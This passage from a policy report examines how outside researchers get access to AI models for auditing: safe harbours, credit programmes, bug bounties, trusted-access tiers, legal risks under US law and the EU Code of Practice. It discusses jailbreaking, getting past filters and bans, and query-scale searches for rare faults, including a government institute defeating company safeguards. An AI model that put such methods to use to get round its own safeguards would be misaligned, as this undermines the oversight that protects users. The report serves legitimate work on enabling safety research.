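No company fully met the criteria for safe harbours, reasons or appeals, and the companies with partial marks for safe harbours had very different policies. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, and each decided for itself whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the paper. Cohere had no safe harbour, but it allowed adversarial tests if researchers reported any forbidden output immediately.

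Individual marks are less reliable than the overall pattern. Meta earned its mark for a researcher programme by letting people download Llama 2, which involved no special scheme for researchers. The paper also contradicts itself in places. For example, its main text lists Anthropic among the companies with bug bounties, but its table marks Anthropic as having none.

### What invited testers receive

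The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts graded the companies, but neither they nor the institute could verify the survey answers. None of the indicators covers account suspensions or appeals, so the index does not update those columns of the 2024 table.

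The index gives more detail on the testers whom companies invite to examine a model before release. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all limit these testers' queries, but less strictly than those of ordinary customers. OpenAI and Meta have also let testers use versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, while Google DeepMind switches off safety filters.

The longest continuous access before the latest release was between two and three weeks at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute recorded three to five weeks for an earlier Google model in the previous edition. Z.ai reported in that edition that it set no query limits for outside testers, but said in 2026 that it had commissioned no outside tests.

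At 200 answers a minute, an automated tester could collect about 6 million answers in three weeks, twice the number needed to find a one-in-a-million fault. But that is a short time for people to design tests, read the answers and investigate anything surprising, so the deadline may restrict invited testers more than the query cap does.

Invited testers also have less freedom to publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's testers may publish findings from the released model but need approval to publish findings from pre-release testing. Anthropic may review and redact its evaluators' reports. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of the findings and has the final say over its content. A company may have good reason to remove a trade secret or instructions for making a weapon, but readers cannot tell whether it also removed an embarrassing result.

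Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults, often restrict publication too. The index describes five.

| Company | What the bounty covers | Highest reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | getting past safeguards on harmful biology; security flaws | $35,000 | non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI | biological risks in GPT-5.5, April to June 2026 | $25,000 | non-disclosure agreement covering prompts, answers and findings |
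| Google | security flaws and abuse in AI products | $20,000 | researcher chooses when, with advance notice |
| Meta | privacy and security flaws | $30,000 | after Meta has had reasonable time to investigate |
| xAI | conventional security flaws only | $20,000 | after xAI closes the report |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty agreements offer researchers large rewards for finding jailbreaks but restrict what they can tell the public about them. The bounties help the companies repair their safeguards but are a poor substitute for an audit.

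### Free credits under the usual rules

Researchers without an invitation can apply for free API credits. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* offers up to $1,000, valid for 12 months, to people at universities and other research organisations, and to non-profits that do research. Applicants must be in a country where OpenAI offers its API. OpenAI reviews applications every three months, and successful applicants usually receive their credits four to six weeks later, so someone who applies just after a review could wait more than four months.

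At the GPT-6 Astra prices used earlier, a $1,000 grant buys about 37,000 questions and answers. That would cover the 7,700 queries needed to compare rejection rates of 10 and 12 percent, which cost about $210. But searching for a one-in-100,000 fault costs $8,100, more than eight grants.

OpenAI's grant does not raise the researcher's rate limits; higher limits require a separate request. OpenAI will not extend expired credits, nor will it transfer credits to a new university if the researcher changes jobs. Anyone who needs more credits must apply again and describe their progress so far.

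Researchers in the programme must still follow OpenAI's usage policies. This is awkward for some of them because OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* invites studies of how people could misuse its models and of methods for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). A researcher who believes such work led to a mistaken warning or suspension can appeal through the help centre, but OpenAI gives no deadline for a decision and no criteria for restoring access.

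Anthropic has two credit programmes. The one for AI safety research usually provides $1,000, and occasionally more, according to the Future of Life Institute. The AI for Science Program, which favours biology and the life sciences, offers up to $20,000 over six months, or 20 times the usual safety grant. Safety researchers also need more computing when they search for rare faults, as scientific projects may.

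Neither programme normally includes unreleased models. On the science programme's page, Anthropic calls red-teaming crucial for safety but refuses to exempt red-teamers from its usage policy. Its staff take action whenever an organisation's prompts reach certain "violation rate thresholds", which the page does not specify. If the rate is the share of prompts that break the rules, an account used only for red-teaming will reach the threshold sooner than an attacker's account that mixes a few forbidden prompts with thousands of ordinary ones. The page gives no route for appeal.

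Under the official rules of Anthropic's programme, the company chooses recipients at its sole discretion, can cancel the programme, and may use recipients' names in its publicity. The rules do not restrict what recipients publish.

Both companies run much larger schemes for researchers who use AI as a tool. In August, Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted one-year Claude subscriptions for scientists. OpenAI plans to give free access to 100,000 academics, according to R&D World. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits eligibility to faculty members and postdoctoral researchers in computer science, mathematics, engineering and several natural sciences. Doctoral students do not qualify, nor do legal scholars or sociologists, who might want to study discrimination by AI systems.

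According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind has a safety research fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year and may give recipients access to the company's models. The institute cites an outside grants directory for this, not Google. It found no grant programme for outside safety research at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. But the last four release the weights of some of their models, so a researcher can download a model and keep testing that version without asking the company for more credits.

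### Access that runs out

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) compared the programmes that African researchers had relied on to evaluate AI. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically. Research credits from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, ran in 12-month cycles, Google's expired at the end of each funding cycle, and Microsoft's lasted as long as the agreement with the researcher. Researchers had to reapply to continue, often in competition with others.

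Adan and colleagues also found that none of the commercial programmes published rules on what researchers could publish, though OpenAI does refer applicants to its general policy on sharing and publication. A researcher planning a critical paper would still want a clear promise that publishing it would not affect their next application.

The comparison is part of a study of 12 African projects carried out between late 2022 and 2025. The team started with more than 200 sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept the projects with enough public documentation. Three researchers independently classified each project, then settled their disagreements. They recorded who designed the evaluation and who controlled its computing power, data, funding and access to models.

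The Uhura project translated two sets of test questions into six African languages and used them to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The African research community Masakhane designed the benchmark, but OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team could publish its results, but the providers could end its access. Adan and colleagues therefore rated it only partly independent. The IrokoBench project combined support from five short-term sources and received the same rating.

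The rating reflects two problems. When a provider updates its model, an evaluator whose credits have expired cannot repeat the test, so the published results may soon describe a model no longer in use. An evaluator who needs the provider's goodwill for the next grant also has a reason to avoid harsh tests or unwelcome findings, even if the provider never asks for this. The study does not show that any of the 12 teams held back, but this would be hard to detect.

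Only two projects received a high rating for independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, paid for its computing with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, and a group of South African universities used its own computers and paid cloud services. But Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

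Neither of these projects audited a closed commercial model. Sunbird trained and tested its own speech-recognition models, and the South African team adapted existing language models. With foundation funding, an auditor of Claude or GPT-6 might not need the provider's credits, but the provider could still close the auditor's account.

Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by national AI safety institutes, to see whether the same dependence appeared in richer countries. In the latest test, Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them. Canada's institute contributed translations and analysis. Neither institute is recorded as running models in any of the three tests. Lack of money is therefore probably not the only explanation, although the documents do not show whether Canada wanted a larger role.

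### How companies choose researchers

Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its programmes. Less well-connected applicants sometimes received no reply. These impressions cannot show how common favouritism was, and Longpre and colleagues suggest that a backlog of applications may explain some of the silence.

OpenAI now promises to e-mail every applicant after the review. Anthropic tells applicants to its science programme that it receives too many applications to reply individually to those it rejects. The volume may explain why it does not give detailed feedback, but a standard rejection e-mail would take very little effort and would let researchers know to look for other funding.

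Both companies also restrict where applicants can live. Anthropic excludes residents of countries including China, Russia, Iran and Myanmar from its science programme, as well as anyone whom US law bars from receiving its services. African teams have obtained credits from OpenAI and others, so the programmes are not closed to poorer countries. However, Adan and colleagues cite research showing that the same useful output costs more in less widely used languages, so a $1,000 grant may pay for a smaller audit in an African language than in English. The developers of AfroBench, a test covering 64 African languages, made a shorter version to reduce the cost for other researchers.

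The companies have sound reasons for selecting applicants. Free credits attract fraud, and OpenAI checks that the applicant and the institution are genuine. Anthropic says fraudsters have exploited its research and education accounts, and it also screens scientific proposals for biological dangers. It says it does not grant exemptions or access to unreleased models because it needs to keep a free programme with many applicants sustainable. Researchers with enough money can buy credits without applying, so a rejection need not end a project.

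These reasons justify checking applicants' identities and rationing free credits. They are weaker reasons for leaving accepted researchers at risk of suspension, because the company has already reviewed them and their projects. Longpre and colleagues complained in 2024 that researchers had to wait for approval from unresponsive programmes or risk losing their accounts. Under the current terms of OpenAI's programme and Anthropic's science programme, even approved researchers risk losing their accounts.

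### Written policies and actual practice

A company's published policy may be a poor guide to how it treats researchers. In the account of Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney suspended researchers most often, and its only mark in their table was for appeals. OpenAI's terms were stricter than its enforcement.

Missing information can also look like a change of policy. In its 2025 survey response, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had received more than five weeks of access. It did not answer the 2026 survey, and the new index lists its testing arrangements as "not specified". Readers cannot tell from this whether xAI has stopped the tests.

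Even careful reviewers can misreport a policy. The 2026 index praises Meta in its summary for bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but its detailed evidence describes Meta's bounty as restricted to privacy and security. Adan and colleagues list the duration of OpenAI's grants as undisclosed, although OpenAI's pages give it as 12 months.

Better evidence would come from the companies' records of how many researchers applied, how many were accepted, how many later lost access, and how long appeals took. OpenAI and Anthropic give none of these figures on their programme pages.

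## Safe harbour proposals and the law

Researchers in a provider's programme still have to follow its usage policy. Those who break it may lose their accounts, and because the policy is part of a contract, the provider can also sue them. Longpre and colleagues point out that the contracts of leading AI companies forbid much of what safety testers do, such as jailbreaking a model or getting it to produce hate speech.

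### What a provider could sue for

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. The provider would have to show that the auditor agreed to the terms and broke them. But it could normally recover only its losses from the breach, which may be very small if the auditor paid full price for every query.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 US anti-hacking law, is more worrying because it also allows criminal prosecution. It forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database in return for money had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database and his reasons did not matter. An auditor who breaks a usage rule through a valid account could make a similar argument. But in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals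 court ruled against a company that kept using Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. An auditor who opens a new account after a ban may be taking the same risk.

Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging people under the CFAA for good-faith security research, which it defines as finding or fixing security flaws while taking care to avoid harm. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, said this "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Someone who tests whether a hiring model prefers one group's CVs, for example, is not looking for a security flaw. The policy also applies only to prosecutors, so a company can still sue.

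Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. An AI provider's software is a copyrighted work, so researchers feared that getting round a filter, a ban or a rate limit might break this law. Companies can sue under it, and wilful violations for commercial gain can be crimes.

Longpre and colleagues call these risks real, but their examples of researchers in legal trouble come from computer security, not AI. Their closest AI example is a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. The allegation shows how a provider might describe unwelcome testing, but OpenAI made it after the newspaper had sued.

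### What the Copyright Office decided in 2024

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from section 1201. Its head, the Register of Copyrights, advises the Librarian of Congress, who adopts the final rule. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. A group of academics, represented by Longpre and Kevin Klyman, joined the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, in supporting a broader version. According to the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), they wanted the exemption to cover good-faith research on the trustworthiness of AI, "not limited to security or safety".

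The U.S. Copyright Office refused researchers an exemption from Section 1201 in October 2024, mainly because it thought they did not need one. Its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) concludes that getting past the usual obstacles in the ways researchers described is unlikely to count as circumvention.

The Register found that researchers could respond to rate limits with techniques such as "backoff", which means waiting after a refusal and then trying again. A program that backs off is therefore obeying the limit. An auditor who needs 300,000 answers can wait for them without breaking copyright law, but the ruling does not help the auditor get them sooner.

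The Register also found that opening a new account with valid credentials is not circumvention, even after a ban. This finding covers what Southen did when Midjourney banned him.

The Register divided safeguards against harmful answers into filters that check prompts and answers, hidden instructions added to the prompt, and training that makes such answers less likely. To count under section 1201, a measure must normally require some information, process or treatment before it gives access to the work, as a password does. None of these safeguards works that way, because an almost unlimited variety of ordinary prompts will pass. A jailbreak prompt also goes through the same steps as any other and leaves the safeguard in place. The Register saw similar problems with treating fine-tuning as circumvention, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training by accident.

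The Office then asked whether the law had deterred anyone. The supporters cited *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreaks. It included only limited tests on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because of rate limits and the risk of suspension. The Register accepted that these controls had harmed the research, but found no evidence that section 1201 had. The researchers never said they would have evaded the controls if the law had allowed it.

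The Register used Southen's case in much the same way. He had opened two more accounts and finished the project, and there was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a claim under section 1201. The Register also objected that Longpre and colleagues had not supported their statements about the cost and trouble the bans caused. The supporters had not named any project that researchers had abandoned because of section 1201. The Office had reason to want at least one example before changing the rules, although people who never start a project leave few records.

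It also warned that a formal government exemption for research jailbreaking could backfire, because a court might conclude that jailbreaking for any other purpose was illegal, when it probably was not.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Office on these exemptions, agreed with most of this analysis but supported an exemption. It thought using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would be circumvention, because developers train models not to reveal them. It also gave more weight to researchers' statements that the law discouraged them. The Justice Department and members of Congress had also called for legal protection for AI research, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

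According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), a lawyer at the Copyright Office told reporters that the refusal was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy". The Office had decided only that section 1201 was the wrong law for the problem.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy nevertheless welcomed the decision. In an article co-written by Harley Geiger, who had represented the Hacking Policy Council before the Office, the Center says that researchers threatened under section 1201 can now cite the ruling in their defence. It also warns that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal. However, the Register's reading is not an exemption, a court could reject it, and it does not affect claims under the CFAA or for breach of contract.

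The Register's reasoning depends on what users do, not why they do it, so it may help people who copy models as much as it helps auditors. If a banned artist can open a new account without breaking section 1201, a customer collecting answers to train a rival model probably can too. A proxy service that pays with stolen cards still commits other offences.

### The next rulemaking

Petitions for the next round of exemptions were due on 24 August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office published its proposals on 28 October. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office plans to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions and has grouped the other requests into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December, opponents by 22 February 2027, and anyone replying to the opponents by 22 March. The new rules will apply from October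 2027 to October 2030.

Anyone seeking an exemption for AI research will have to address the Copyright Office's 2024 findings. The best new evidence would be a project that researchers dropped on legal advice, or a letter in which an AI company threatened a claim under section 1201. More reports of suspended accounts would not help, because the Office has already accepted that suspensions hinder research and found that section 1201 does not cause them.

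### A promise not to sue

Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two voluntary promises, which do not depend on a change in the law. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people for good-faith research on the company's models. It should cover research on every kind of answer that the usage policy forbids, including biased or abusive ones, and not just security flaws.

In return, researchers must follow a vulnerability disclosure policy, a set of rules for reporting faults. These rules typically cover when a researcher must tell the company about a fault, how long the researcher must then wait before publishing it, and how to protect users' private data. They may be stricter for the most dangerous methods. Researchers must also avoid harming users or disrupting the service.

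The proposed safe harbour does not require researchers to get approval beforehand. If a dispute arises, a court decides whether the researcher kept to the rules. Longpre and colleagues take this idea from a proposal by Abdo and colleagues (2022) for research on social media, which sets conditions on how people conduct research rather than on who may do it. An artist with no university post would have the same protection as a professor, but someone who sold a jailbreak to criminals could not claim it.

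According to Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. Anthropic and Meta had reserved "final and sole discretion" over that judgement. A researcher whose results embarrassed the company would then depend on its goodwill. The company might judge fairly, but researchers cannot know this before they publish, when they need the assurance.

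A company offering a safe harbour cannot promise that the state will not prosecute researchers. In some countries, deliberately generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance or pass laws for researchers who test whether models can produce them.

### Why a promise not to sue does not stop suspensions

A provider can close an account without going to court, because its terms let it stop serving a customer who breaks the rules. In most of the cases described earlier, the provider did so within a day or two. A company could keep a promise not to sue Southen and still ban all four of his accounts. Longpre and several co-authors add that a legal safe harbour does not prevent rate limiting either. Their post, which accompanies the proposal, was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at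 Columbia University.

Suspension is also more common than a lawsuit. The works discussed here report many warnings and bans but no lawsuit by an AI company against an outside auditor. For most researchers, a promise not to sue therefore protects against the less likely penalty, though it may be valuable to a university whose lawyers have to approve the project.

Longpre and colleagues therefore also ask for a technical safe harbour, a promise that good-faith researchers will not lose their accounts. They suggest that companies could provide this by letting trusted bodies such as universities decide who gets access, or by setting up a fair process for appealing suspensions.

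Their most detailed plan combines registration with appeals. Before starting, the researcher sends the company a form with their name, API key, institution and colleagues, the subject and timetable of the research, and any topics that would break the usage policy. If the system later flags the account, staff look for the form and may suspend the account if there isn't one. If there is, they check whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, whether the forbidden prompts match the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.

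A company that still has concerns may suspend the account, but it must explain its reasons to the institution or the project's supervisor. The researcher can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, under published criteria and within a fair time, such as 30 days.

This plan would have helped only some of the researchers described earlier. It would give a university group a named contact and a deadline, but Southen and log4j would probably have failed its requirement to belong to a recognised institution. The technical safe harbour is therefore narrower than the legal one, which considers only conduct. The 30-day limit is also not especially generous, since log4j recovered the account in 11 days without any such process.

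Like any declared account, a registered one gives the provider an opportunity to prepare better answers. The plan doesn't raise rate limits either.

### Attackers who claim to be researchers

The obvious objection to a safe harbour is that attackers would use it too. This objection has some support, since Anthropic says that people often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education and security research.

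Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on obeying the law and the disclosure rules. An attacker who breaks them gains no protection, and companies can still enforce their policies against misuse.

This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour. A person who obtains instructions for a weapon and keeps them secret has not followed a disclosure policy, and calling the work research would not help in court. Most attackers also have little reason to want the promise, because someone who uses a false name and a stolen card is relying on not being found.

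It is less convincing for the technical safe harbour, because the provider has to decide what to do while the queries are arriving. Suppose a registered account begins sending hundreds of variations of a prompt about explosives. If the provider leaves the account open until a reviewer has studied the case, an attacker may get the answer first. If it suspends the account at once, an honest researcher loses access during the appeal.

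The registration plan deals with this by letting the provider suspend an account first when it has serious concerns. That protects the public but makes the promise much weaker than the name "safe harbour" suggests. Registered researchers would still be less likely to lose their accounts by mistake and more likely to recover them, which is a considerable improvement on an unexplained ban.

The provider could also respond in proportion to the danger. Wrongly letting a registered researcher generate a thousand rude jokes does little harm, so the provider could exempt such prompts from automatic suspension with almost no risk. Exempting detailed questions about growing a dangerous virus would be riskier. Longpre and colleagues want one safe harbour to cover all prohibited outputs, but companies would probably accept it sooner for bias or copyright than for weapons.

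They admit that their proposal needs fuller engagement with its critics and more evidence about how it would affect misuse. A company could supply some of this evidence by registering a few hundred researchers and reporting how many abused the exemption.

### When the harm is a copied model

Judging conduct afterwards works less well against copying a model. In traditional security research, a tester finds a flaw and reports it, and the company repairs it. A judge can check whether the tester sent the report and left users' data alone. A copier may send only harmless questions and break the rules later, by using a private computer to train a model on the answers.

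To bring a case, the provider would first have to suspect that another company's model had been trained on its answers. The hidden marks tested in the October benchmark seldom gave clear evidence of this. Even if the provider had proof, a court could not remove what the model had learned from those answers from every existing copy. The court would also struggle to calculate damages, because outsiders cannot easily measure how much the answers helped. If the copier is a laboratory in another country, the provider may never collect the damages.

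A company copying a model could meet some of the safe harbour conditions. The competitor and the auditor who asked the same 50,000 questions could be one company, which publishes an accurate table of errors while secretly using the correct answers for training. It would be falsely claiming to act only as a researcher, even though its report to the provider was genuine.

A legal safe harbour would make model copying only slightly worse. Copiers already run large campaigns without one, and a rule against training on the model's answers would deny them legal protection if they were caught. A technical safe harbour would help them more, because it could spare them from having to keep replacing banned accounts.

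Finding a one-in-100,000 fault takes 300,000 queries, five times as many as Muennighoff and colleagues used to collect examples of mathematical reasoning. An exemption that allowed this search would therefore also allow more than enough queries to copy a valuable skill. The subject of the questions helps to distinguish auditing from copying, since 300,000 answers to one narrow kind of medical question would not teach a model mathematics. The distinction is harder to make when an auditor runs a broad benchmark.

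To guard against copying, the provider needs to make some decisions in advance. The registration form already asks for the subject and timetable, and it could also ask for the number of queries and how long the researcher will keep the answers. Staff could then investigate an account that registered for 10,000 questions on hiring and sent 100,000 on programming. This would limit how much a dishonest researcher could take before being caught, but the provider still wouldn't know what happened to the answers afterwards.

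Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies will worry about their intellectual property and that giving more people access makes it harder to ensure that everyone follows the rules. They wrote in March 2024, almost two years before Anthropic described the campaign of 16 million exchanges, and did not analyse copying separately.

### What companies promised next

OpenAI's wider safe harbour, which dates from January 2024, covers "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues called this the closest any company had come to a full legal safe harbour, but said it was still unclear which activities it covered. The word "academic" also makes it unclear whether journalists and artists are protected.

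Few companies followed. In June 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who found faults, and called for the kind of protection available to security researchers. Eight months later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

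Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in January 2026, still suited traditional security testing better than audits. It protects people who test a system for "the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability, and limits them to what is needed to prove it exists. An auditor who keeps testing after the first bad answer to measure how often the fault occurs might therefore breach the policy. Anthropic also asks researchers to agree the timing of publication with the company, although it recognises their right to publish.

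In the same month, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt. HackerOne had an interest in the subject because it sold testing services and had supported the failed 2024 petition, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026).

A company that adopts the text recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, which matters because liability under the CFAA depends on authorisation. The company also promises not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work.

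The exemption from the terms could also protect a researcher's account, but HackerOne does not promise in its announcement that automated systems will stop suspending researchers. A classifier that flags jailbreaks will not exempt researchers covered by the agreement unless the company sets it up to do so. The protection also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a shop builds a chatbot on Claude and adopts the text, it can authorise tests of its chatbot, but Anthropic could still suspend the shop's API account because of the testers' prompts.

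Anthropic is a HackerOne customer but has not necessarily adopted the new text. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had generally kept tighter control of their testing programmes, and neither company replied to its questions. OpenAI, for example, chooses the members of its network of outside testers and assigns their work, which for some is only five to ten hours a year.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, calls for independent auditors with deep and secure access to a company's confidential information. They would work by agreement with the company, so they would have little to fear from an automatic ban. They could examine far more than queries can reveal, but the proposal would not protect someone who finds a fault without being invited to look.

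### Governments and legislators

In June 2025, a group of academics appointed by California's governor published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which supported safe harbours for outside evaluators similar to those for security researchers. California's main law on advanced AI, passed that September, protects certain employees who report serious dangers but gives outside testers no safe harbour.

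Some European governments are considering legal protection for security researchers. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that Latvia consulted the public until 28 August on adding a safe harbour for researchers to its cybersecurity law. In the United Kingdom, a proposed defence under the Computer Misuse Act would cover only 300 of 69,600 researchers, according to an earlier issue of *Policy Pulse*. Both proposals are meant for people who look for security flaws, so they may not help someone who audits a model for bias.

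The European Union has gone furthest on AI models specifically. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models. Under Measure 3.5, companies that sign this chapter agree to give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to their models after release. This covers the most capable versions on the market, their written reasoning, and the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. Companies must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants.

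The same measure rules out legal retaliation, such as lawsuits, and technical retaliation, such as suspensions, against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results. Longpre and colleagues had proposed covering both. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The signatories also promise not to train models on the evaluators' questions and answers without permission.

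Appendix 3.4 covers the resources of evaluation teams, including time, computing power and access to the model. Under Appendix 3.5, companies must also arrange independent outside evaluations as part of their risk assessment, unless the model is similar to a safe one or they cannot find qualified evaluators.

The Code binds only companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused to sign. Companies outside the Code must still comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires them to evaluate their most capable models, but they can show compliance in other ways. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that breaks a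 promise in the Code does not automatically violate the Act, but it would find it harder to rely on the Code as proof of compliance.

The ban on retaliation applies to evaluators the company gives access to under Measure 3.5. An ordinary customer who finds a fault, as Boucher did at Midjourney, would not clearly qualify. It is also unclear whether a suspension counts as retaliation when a classifier triggers it in response to a prompt and nobody at the company has looked at the account. If it does not, a company could keep its promise under the Code while its software kept suspending evaluators.

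## Ways to tell auditors from attackers

Promising not to punish honest researchers helps only if the provider can tell them from attackers, which it can't always do from the queries alone. Providers need other evidence, such as who the researchers work for and what they plan to test. They can also have researchers work in an environment where an attacker could do little harm.

Providers have tried some arrangements for telling auditors from attackers, and others exist only as proposals. They differ in how easily an attacker could gain access, how easily the provider could shut out a critic, whether the auditor tests the model the public uses, and who sees the test questions.

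### Trusted-access tiers

A trusted-access tier loosens restrictions for users whose identity or purpose the provider has checked. OpenAI and Anthropic run such tiers for cybersecurity, where looking for a flaw to repair resembles looking for one to exploit.

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme partly to deal with false positives. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, its classifiers rerouted suspicious requests from the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2, and legitimate work could occasionally trigger the switch. Users could regain the stronger model by verifying their identity. OpenAI hoped very few would need to, but by April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)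 reported that many people defending computer systems were still getting high refusal rates from the leading models in August.

The programme now has two tiers. OpenAI offers Daybreak Blue to individuals and organisations for defensive work, such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red is only for organisations and adds models trained for more advanced work, such as building a working attack to prove that a flaw is dangerous. Individuals must pass a government ID check and sign in with a physical security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

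Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | individuals and organisations | no default limit | two days |
| Red Team Access | organisations that test security by attacking systems | up to 75 | two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | organisations that test critical infrastructure | up to 25 | none |

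To get Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs one proof of its standing, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. The US government helps review applications for the highest tier.

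These checks make things harder for impostors. A proxy service cannot easily resell an account that needs a physical key, and Anthropic makes members replace their API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. But the lowest tiers admit individuals, and the proxy trade already recruits real people to pass identity checks. OpenAI concedes on its application form that its measures cannot prevent all misuse. Neither company states on its programme pages how many people it has admitted, rejected or caught abusing their access.

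Both companies could use the programmes to shut out a critic. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's broader contract lets it suspend a member without a refund to protect its services "or its business". A member organisation that gives false information on the form or fails to report a change commits a material breach.

Verification errors can also cost honest users their access. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised, but those removed had to reapply with no guarantee of getting back in. When an applicant fails verification, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it.

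AppSec Santa (2026) gives a more favourable account from a security researcher. Claude blocked the researcher in the morning, and Anthropic approved them that afternoon. Based on who was admitted first, the researcher thought published findings, conference talks and a link to a known organisation counted most. A doctoral student working on a first project might have none of these.

Even a quick decision may come too late in an emergency. Anthropic's two-day target, though fast for an application, is slow for a company with intruders in its network. A commentator in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* said that Daybreak Blue fixed the gap that had left Hugging Face's staff unable to use the leading models during the attack on their site. But Daybreak Blue would only help a company that had joined before it was attacked.

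The main drawback for auditors is that members do not test the model the public uses. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models carried out requests involving advanced attack techniques. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 2.0 percent, because the tier removed the filters outside the model but the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent. A Red member could therefore learn a good deal about what OpenAI's technology can do, but almost nothing about what an ordinary customer can get from it.

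The tiers also exclude most kinds of audit. Members of OpenAI's programme may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and Anthropic relaxes only its cybersecurity safeguards. Someone testing a model for hiring bias has no tier to apply for. Neither programme includes zero data retention by default, so the provider can normally keep the test questions.

### Accounts exempt from bans

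A provider can instead leave its filters on but exempt a particular account from bans. The UK's AI Security Institute had this exemption when it used hundreds of thousands of queries to defeat safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute notes that repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned.

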